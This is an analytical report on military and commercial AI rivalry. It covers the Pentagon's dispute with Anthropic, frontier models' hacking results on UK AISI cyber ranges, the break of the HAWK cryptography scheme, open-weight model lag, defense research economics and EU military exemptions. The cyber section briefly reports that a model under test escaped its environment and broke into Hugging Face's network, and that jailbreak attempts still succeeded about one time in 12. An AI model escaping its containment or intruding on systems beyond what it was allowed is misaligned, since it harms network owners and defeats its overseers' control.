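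The threat may discourage other firms even if Anthropic eventually wins. Trade groups told Lin's court that contractors had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that builds one product for military and civilian customers may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to maintain two versions.

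### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic lost the agreement, its place on the department's networks and some business elsewhere. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. Lin's order in March then blocked the broadest measures, so nobody knows how much Anthropic would have lost if Hegseth's ban had stayed in force.

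Anthropic also gained good publicity. On the weekend after Trump's announcement, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and their spending probably depended more on how well Claude writes software than on the company's views on autonomous weapons.

Strong commercial demand therefore helped OpenAI, Google and xAI build models good enough to replace Claude, which made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem for the department. It also gave Anthropic enough other income to refuse and keep growing. A startup that sells drones or targeting software only to the military would have had no such income, and could have gone out of business before a court heard its case.

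## Cyber capability as a by-product of commercial models, 2026

Mythos's skill at finding security flaws came mainly from commercial rather than military demand. Businesses were paying Anthropic and its rivals for models that could write software and work through long tasks, and those models also became better at breaking into computers.

### Why coding skill carries over

To repair a program, a programmer has to find where it does something its author did not intend, and an intruder looks for the same places. Suppose a shop's website displays any invoice whose number a visitor types in, without checking whose invoice it is. A programmer who notices this can add the missing check, while an intruder can use the flaw to read other customers' invoices.

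A serious break-in usually takes many such discoveries in a row, with many failed attempts in between. Commercial coding agents do similar work when they spend hours on a large program, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, believes attack skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy rather than from training specifically for attacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

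If AISI is right, developers will find it hard to keep hacking skill out of their models. They could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but a model that cannot recognize a missing check in code is also a worse programmer. That leaves them mainly with refusals, monitoring and limits on who can use the model.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

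Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Opus 4.6 had averaged 9.8 steps with a tenth as many tokens. An attacker can therefore get further by spending more on compute, without knowing more about hacking. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

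AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a company network. The builders of The Last Ones planted weaknesses for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no deliberate way in.

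| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that ran to completion |
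| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview. AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

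The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be lower. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. At $168 an attempt, a 22% failure rate would matter little to a state.

The test conditions are a bigger reason for caution. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. This caveat matters less for governments, which can get versions that refuse fewer requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start by granting it extra access. It is unclear how much longer the attacks would have taken without that access.

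Zero Energy also had no security team watching for intruders. The networks that an intelligence agency most wants to enter usually have one, and a 15-hour attack gives the team time to notice the intruder and shut them out. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, because tests on undefended systems may soon be too easy to measure further progress.

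Tests on real products produced less dramatic results. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, had models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into a real network belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

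### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Large quantum computers could one day solve some of the problems now used, so governments and companies have been switching to "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove that a message is genuine), was a candidate for one of the new American standards and had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of steps needed to break it from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

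The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no one. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling, while the real version has at least ten.

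*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could easily check that the HAWK attack worked by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The findings that followed in December are much harder for outsiders to assess, because the companies have kept them secret.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
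| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI, to the US government | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| December 2 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Advice to speed up the switch to post-quantum methods; "a significant threat" |
| December 2 | NSA and two other federal bodies | Discoveries by American companies; no immediate and widespread threat |
| December 2–3 | Eight technology companies | Advice to switch "as soon as possible" |
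| By December 3 | NCSC | An undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use; no immediate threat |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI, to the public | The findings were theirs; no algorithms named |

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had "promptly" told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long officials knew before the public did. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

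The warnings did not make clear how serious the weaknesses were. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older cryptographic methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other early reactions. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both could be right, since Prince was advising people on what to replace and may have preferred to be too cautious. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that by December 5 the administration and the two companies were coordinating their statements to calm the public.

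The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The companies can answer that publishing the details would help attackers before anyone had time to switch encryption methods. But the NSA both protects American government systems and intercepts foreign communications, so a weakness that it must fix at home might be useful to it abroad.

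There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the findings this way, and its advice to switch will reach foreign governments too. But switching protects only new messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later. Any state, including the United States, that has stored other countries' traffic could benefit from a weakness long after everyone has fixed it.

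### Who gets a model first

Governments have mainly responded by asking for access, warnings and restrictions before a model reaches the public. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before OpenAI released it. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told companies to prepare for AI-driven attacks within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. China's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns about AI's cyber risks.

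After models began to escape from tests, the White House worked with AI firms on safety measures that it kept secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology companies were suggesting ways to keep their federal contracts. Secrecy makes sense if publishing the measures would show people how to get around them, but it also makes it hard for rival firms or Congress to check whether every developer accepted the same ones.

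Firms have also restricted their own releases. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. On September 1, it announced that Astra had reached it and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

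AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with the Critical rating. The results fit the part of the rating about attacking a protected target when given a general goal better than the part about many real systems, because Zero Energy is a single simulation.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in 12 still worked. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers risky, but it has to identify those accounts first.

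Staged release costs a firm some sales, because customers who have to wait can go to a competitor, while a government that gets the model early bears none of that cost. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time, so they had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that they were being careful.

### What is known about use by states

There is little evidence that states use these models for spying or attack, as one would expect of secret operations. The NSA had reportedly begun to use Mythos, but it is unclear whether it was looking for flaws to repair or to exploit. Anthropic's terms allowed defense customers to do either.

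Anthropic reported in late 2025 that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude, an American commercial model, for an espionage campaign in which the AI did almost all the work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country. The report concludes that the United States must quickly build "cyber overmatch", which is the kind of work Booz Allen sells as a defense contractor. Its account of the August activity relies on suspicion and second-hand reports, so it is weak evidence of what China can do. It is more useful as an example of how commercial models are used in political arguments for more military spending.

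### How long a head start lasts

A state that gets the best closed models first has an advantage until its rivals can use something equally good. Any government can download open-weight models, so their lag behind the best closed models is the easiest measure of how long that advantage lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

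If the lag reported by Epoch AI holds, open-weight models would have caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, and would reach GPT-6.2 Astra's level in May or June 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps of April 2026.

A lead in months can be converted into a difference in ability. In February AISI estimated that the cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably had doubled in length every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. On that trend, a lead of L months multiplies task length by 2^(L/4.7), so a lead of six to seven months multiplies it by 2.4 to 2.8. If a rival's model could complete a ten-hour task, the leader's could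 complete one of 24 to 28 hours. Newer models have beaten the trend, which would make the gap larger for the same lead.

A state does not get all of this time, because it has to put the model to work:

useful head start = open-weight lag + early access − time to put the model into service

If an agency gets a model one month before its public release, and rivals can download an equally good one 6.5 months after that release, the agency has 7.5 months before rivals can catch up. The American military probably needs about three months to adopt a new version of a familiar model, which leaves a head start of 4.5 months. If the model comes from a new supplier and takes eight months to install, rivals could download an equally good one half a month before American staff had the original. A small team of specialists inside an intelligence agency may well move faster than the Pentagon as a whole.

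The real head start may be even shorter, because Chinese developers could have better models than those they publish, and criminals and spies can buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither got as far as the best closed models. Open-weight models' safeguards offer little protection. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

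Uren's conclusion goes a little too far. Restricting a model cannot keep its abilities from spreading, but a delay of a few months is enough to repair a lot of software. It is also unclear whether the lag applies to cryptography, because Epoch AI did not measure the kind of mathematical research behind the December findings. Those findings came from models that only the companies could use. A state that downloads a good model also still needs people who know which networks are worth entering and what to do once inside.

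### The case for the defenders

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter in August warning of coming cyberattacks and urging organizations to use the remaining months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they feared hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets. The companies also argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years.

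*When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes weekly sessions in which British government staff used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws. AISI tried several models on its own cloud systems for two weeks, and found and fixed a fault that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) noted that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer and that, as of September, there had been no comparable rise in attacks.

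Cryptography may benefit even more. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI could not have learned to break codes at a better time, because the world is still choosing replacements for the old ones. The HAWK design, for example, failed before anyone depended on it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes more generally from the December warnings that organizations should be able to switch methods quickly instead of trusting any single one.

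Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little by breaking something on the target's network, but a hospital that lets an AI agent change its systems risks an outage, so someone has to test each repair first. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each.

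AI-driven attacks had begun to increase by November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen the rise since September and linked it partly to cheap, capable open models. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses that organizations could already have fixed, but they were doing it faster and at lower cost.

For a state, the value of early access therefore depends on how it uses the time. If an agency keeps a flaw secret in order to spy, its advantage ends when someone else finds the flaw, and its own country's computers remain exposed until then. Reporting the flaw gives up that advantage, and the resulting patch protects foreign users too.

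## Which race sped up the other: the cases compared

Businesses paid for the coding ability that made frontier models useful to intelligence agencies, but missile and moon programs paid for the first integrated circuits. The table compares all seven cases. "Lag" is the time one side took to adopt what the other already used. For the dispute over limits, it is instead the time the Pentagon took to replace a supplier.

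| Case | Who paid at the margin | Who set the specification | First use | Lag | Direction of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1958–1970 | US government | Fairchild for Apollo; a missile contractor for Minuteman II | Space and military | About 2 years | State rivalry sped up the market |
| VHSIC and Strategic Computing, 1979–1994 | Pentagon, with money from VHSIC contractors | Pentagon | Chips: commercial. AI: military research | Chips: 10 years or more in 1980. Self-driving vehicles: decades | Weak in both directions |
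| Export limits, 1991–2026 | Commercial buyers | Chipmakers, within US limits | Commercial | Months, for the PLA and DeepSeek | State rivalry cut sales to China and probably sped up Chinese chipmaking |
| Drones in Ukraine, 2022–2026 | Consumers, then Ukraine's government | Drone makers, then the armed forces | Commercial | Days for camera drones | The market sped up the military, whose orders sped up defense startups |
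| Pentagon purchases of AI, 2012–2026 | Gamers, businesses and investors | Mostly AI firms | Commercial | About 3 months for a new version, 7 to 9 for a new supplier | The market sped up the military |
| Limits set by Google and Anthropic, 2018–2026 | Commercial customers | Disputed | Commercial | About 6 months to replace Claude | The market gave the Pentagon other suppliers |
| Cyber capability, 2026 | Businesses that buy coding models | AI firms | Commercial | None where agencies get a model before release | The market sped up states |

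Commercial customers supplied the decisive money in all five cases that began after 1990, although in Ukraine this is true only of the original drones. The five cases are not independent evidence, because three involve the same few American AI firms in the same few years and a fourth is about those firms' chips. Integrated circuits are the only clear case in which state rivalry sped up a whole commercial industry, but every later case depends on that industry.

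The lag between commercial release and military use has also shrunk from years to months, partly because software is easier to deliver than hardware. As a result, anything that speeds up commercial releases soon speeds up military adoption too.

### Does the size of the market explain the pattern?

One hypothesis is that military demand leads while a market is small, and commercial demand leads once it is large. Integrated circuits fit this closely. By Tilton's figures, the government accounted for 71% of the growth in annual sales between 1962 and 1965, but only 25% over the next three years. The VHSIC program fits too, since the Pentagon spent far more on it than on the early circuits but still could not regain its influence over chipmakers.

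Strategic Computing does not fit this pattern because its technology did not yet work well enough to sell. A small market gives a military buyer an opportunity only if somebody can already make the product.

Neural networks are a more awkward exception. Hardly anyone was buying them in 2012, so the hypothesis predicts that a military customer would have paid for their expensive early development. Instead, gamers had paid for the chips, and technology companies with large advertising and software businesses paid for the research. Investors later paid for frontier models long before the models earned enough to cover their costs. Fairchild had no comparable source of money in 1962, when venture capital was a tiny industry.

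The hypothesis therefore needs two more conditions. Military demand leads when a technology already works, costs too much for civilian buyers, and has no other source of long-term funding. Guided drones in Ukraine meet all three conditions, which may be why military orders matter so much to their makers. Frontier models do not meet the last one. The hypothesis also covers only what governments buy, so it does not account for export limits, which changed the chip market in China without any Pentagon chip orders.

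### What defense research does to private research

Seven cases, all of them famous, cannot establish an average effect. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) used much broader data in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* and found that government-funded research adds to private research rather than replacing it. A 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research.

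The 2020 revision of their working paper uses two datasets. One covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. The other follows French firms from 1980 to 2015. In both, a simple comparison of public and private spending could mislead, because governments may favor industries that are already booming or try to rescue declining ones.

To avoid this problem, the economists needed changes in public funding that had nothing to do with an industry's prospects. They used defense budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. For each country, industry and year they calculated:

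predicted defense research = expected share of the industry × the country's total defense research

The economists took each industry's expected share from American and French figures for the previous year, weighted by how closely the country's patents resembled American and French ones. This kept each government's own preferences out of the calculation as far as possible. When a defense budget jumps after an attack, the expected share of the increase is large for aerospace and very small for textiles. The economists used this prediction as an instrumental variable, measuring how private research changed the following year in response to only the part of public funding that the prediction explained.

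The preferred estimate is an elasticity of 0.518, meaning 10% more public research leads to about 5% more private research. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 9%. Among individual French firms, the increase was only 1.2% and not statistically significant at the 5% level. The industry figure may be higher because a firm's rivals also respond, by learning from its research or trying to keep up with it.

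Percentages can hide how much money is involved. The additional private spending per public dollar is:

extra private research per public dollar = elasticity × (private research ÷ public research)

In American aerospace in 2002, private research spending was $5.3 billion and public research spending was $4.3 billion, so each public dollar brought in about 64 cents of private research. At the average values in the OECD data, each public dollar brought in about $6, because private research was much larger relative to public research.

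This formula does not work for AI. If private spending were 500 times public spending, the formula would imply that each public dollar brings in about $260 of private spending, which is implausible. The elasticity comes from industries in which governments paid for a noticeable part of the research, and there is no reason to expect it to hold where they pay for almost none. Both datasets also end before frontier models existed. The study is good evidence that military research money can speed up commercial research, but it does not measure the size of this effect in AI or examine whether commercial research speeds up military research.

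Moretti and colleagues also found that military spending on things other than research, such as weapons and wages, had no detectable link to private research. This seems to contradict the history of integrated circuits, where purchases mattered more than grants. But they point out that large increases in military buying usually go to existing technology, and Apollo's circuits were new. They also cite a 2013 study by Mirko Draca that did link American military purchases to more patents and research, so the effect of such purchases remains uncertain.

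The economists also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. Their sample does not include China, but if the effect extends there, an American program meant to get ahead of China could also help Chinese firms.

Defense research is not necessarily the best way for a government to speed up industry, as Moretti and colleagues acknowledge. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimate returns of 140% to 210% on American nondefense research since the Second World War. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, describes nondefense research as more strongly linked to productivity than defense research, though the link takes longer to appear.

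### The Pentagon's money beside the market's

The four contracts that the Pentagon announced in July 2025 were worth at most $800 million together. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital investment that year, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The ratio is:

$0.8 billion ÷ $410 billion ≈ 0.2%

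The comparison is rough because only Google appears on both lists, some of Amazon's investment goes into warehouses, and contract revenue is being compared with capital spending. The contracts also ran for two years, so the annual ratio is about 0.1%. Even if the Pentagon had paid ten times as much, the unadjusted ratio would have been only about 2%.

The Pentagon's latest budget request would change this picture. It asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal year 2026, most of it for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). For fiscal year 2027, it asked for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, MeriTalk reports. The categories differ, so the increase is not exactly fourfold, but $46 billion of the new request is for a single program that had no funding in the previous two years.

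The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) proposes a program called Sovereign AI Infrastructure, which would replace scattered clusters of AI chips, bought as the need arose, with government-owned infrastructure. The program would pay for regional computing centers near the combatant commands, a core facility for training models, and small computing units in containers for use in the field. A separate $53.6 billion would go to drones and defenses against them.

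The $46 billion equals 11% of what the four technology firms invested in 2025 and about 6% of what Tom's Hardware expected them to invest in 2026. The program would last several years, so its annual share would be lower, but it would still be large enough for chipmakers to plan for the Pentagon as a customer. It is less certain to speed up the market, because a large military order may mostly take scarce chips from other buyers.

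Congress seems unlikely to provide the money in this form. The whole $46 billion is in a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defense in July, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the midterm elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). After the Democrats won, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged the package "likely off the table". Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

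Senate appropriators moved almost $69 billion of the package into their regular defense bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for new munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for missile defense and $5.7 billion for F-35 jets. If all three came out of the $69 billion, about $13 billion would remain for everything else, far less than the AI program needs.

Smaller purchases have had similar trouble. In June 2026 Trump signed two directives ordering the government to adopt AI faster. Later that month the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funds. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) found nothing in the request dedicated to the AI software those directives required. Commands mostly buy such software from the accounts that fund training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Lackey works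 for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military and would benefit from the money. But the budget figures support the complaint that officials have demanded faster adoption without funding it.

### Rivalry as an argument for speed

Money may be the wrong measure of the state's influence, because a government can also speed up AI firms by approving a power line, exempting them from a law or letting them sell a chip. If such decisions raised the four technology firms' investment by just 1%, the increase would be $4.1 billion, about five times the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts. Firms and officials have often justified these decisions by pointing to China.

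**Subsidies.** In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included about $39 billion in incentives for chip factories. The White House promoted it partly as a way to counter China. The money went to commercial factories that sell most of their output to non-military buyers.

**Permits.** In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them.

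**Lighter rules.** In March 2025, OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. That spring, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Lawfare quotes an advertisement for the moratorium that said "we can't let China get the upper hand" and a technology lobbyist who said that differing state laws would slow the country down. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December, Trump signed an order that also cited a race with adversaries and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

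**Chips.** Nvidia and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from America's rivalry with China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted to keep selling chips to China, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, that America should tighten its export controls. Each position also suited his company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

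**Military budgets.** In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cited the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify spending almost $1.1 trillion.

These examples show that people use the argument, but not that it decides the outcome. The Senate vote on the moratorium was almost unanimous despite the advertisements, and Trump's appeal for the $350 billion package had not persuaded the Senate by late November. Officials who approve data centers also want jobs and economic growth, and might have approved them anyway. The political channel could easily matter more than the Pentagon's contracts, but nobody has measured it the way Moretti and colleagues measured research funding.

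### Critics of the race and its defenders

Critics think firms have helped create the rivalry they cite. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the firms' argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One example is Alexandr Wang's open letter to Trump in January 2025. Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI firms and the military. If the critics are right, the influence is circular. Firms that want to grow faster persuade officials that China is about to win, officials remove obstacles and raise military spending, and China has more reason to respond.

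Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even if no one was racing. The Lawfare article adds that military AI, unlike a race, keeps accumulating with no finish line, and that a lead is hard to hold because rivals quickly copy what they learn. The Wire China argues that China does not appear to be racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had nevertheless recommended a Manhattan Project-scale effort to reach AGI first.

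Some people think the danger lies in moving too slowly on AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Andreessen invests in AI companies, but other evidence supports the case. The PLA has published thousands of notices of AI-related contracts, and its suppliers adopted DeepSeek within months. This matters even if China is not pursuing AGI, because an army can use a model well short of AGI to find flaws in software or plan supply routes.

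Some of the critics' claims have also weakened over time. He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", report the objection that the idea exaggerates China's AI capabilities. That objection is harder to maintain now that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. The point about copying can support either side. If rivals catch up in half a year, a lead is worth less, but a country that stops also loses its lead sooner.

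Some of the firms' requests fit the argument about China better than others. Faster permits for data centers would at least give American developers more compute. But the moratorium would have blocked many state laws that had little to do with military power, such as rules on how insurers or landlords use AI, so a senator could accept everything the defense planners said about the PLA and still see no reason to vote for the moratorium.

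## Safety rules that stop at the military boundary

Most laws on civilian AI exempt military work. Military rules cover weapons and the people who use them, and have little effect on how companies train models. A company that develops an AI system only for an army can therefore avoid many of the safety duties it would have if it sold to civilians.

### Europe's exclusions

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices, such as scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Article 2 of the act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor's work for an army as well as the army's own.

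The AI Act's military exemption covers only "exclusively" military purposes. According to the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a company that offers a system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the act, though the army can still use that system for military purposes without following it. If someone uses a purely military system for policing or disaster relief, even temporarily, the act applies, and the new user must make sure the system complies before using it that way.

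A court may narrow the national security part of the exclusion. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) cites a 2020 ruling in which the EU's highest court limited such exceptions to activities that involve no private company. Article 2 does not make that distinction. EU data protection law can still apply, for example when a security agency uses personal data that an internet company collected.

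The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defense entirely (Council of Europe, 2024). It also lets members exempt AI activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. The European Commission (2025) traces the defense exclusion to the organization's own statute, so the negotiators had little choice about it, but they chose to exempt national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption", and Verfassungsblog finds it hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption.

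Finabel (2026), an organization that helps European armies work together, found no binding legislation on the use of AI in conflict, either in the EU or internationally. The general laws of war still apply, whatever technology an army uses.

### The same model for a bank and an army

Suppose a developer sells the same frontier model to a bank in Madrid, which uses it to help decide who gets a loan, and to the Spanish army, which uses it to suggest targets.

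| | The bank | The army |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer must document it, test it for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | The same duties, because it is the same model |
| Finished system | The provider must manage risks, check the data and allow for human oversight | No duties under the AI Act; military purchasing and certification standards |
| Everyday use | The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights | The laws of war, including a legal review of new weapons |
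| Major changes for this customer | Whoever makes them can take on the provider's duties | No duties under the AI Act |

Some of the bank's protections have not taken effect yet. Most high-risk duties under the act were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027.

If the developer retrains the army's copy to refuse fewer requests, earlier test results may no longer hold for it, and the act does not require anyone to repeat the tests. A model built only for armies would probably be exempt even from the duties that apply to the base model. Lawyers could dispute this, because the exclusion mentions AI systems but not the models inside them.

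According to Verfassungsblog, the act's requirements are basic, and building a separate product just to avoid them would probably not be worth the expense. This is plausible for a frontier model, which is very expensive to train, but less so for a startup whose targeting software has no civilian customers.

### American states and company policies

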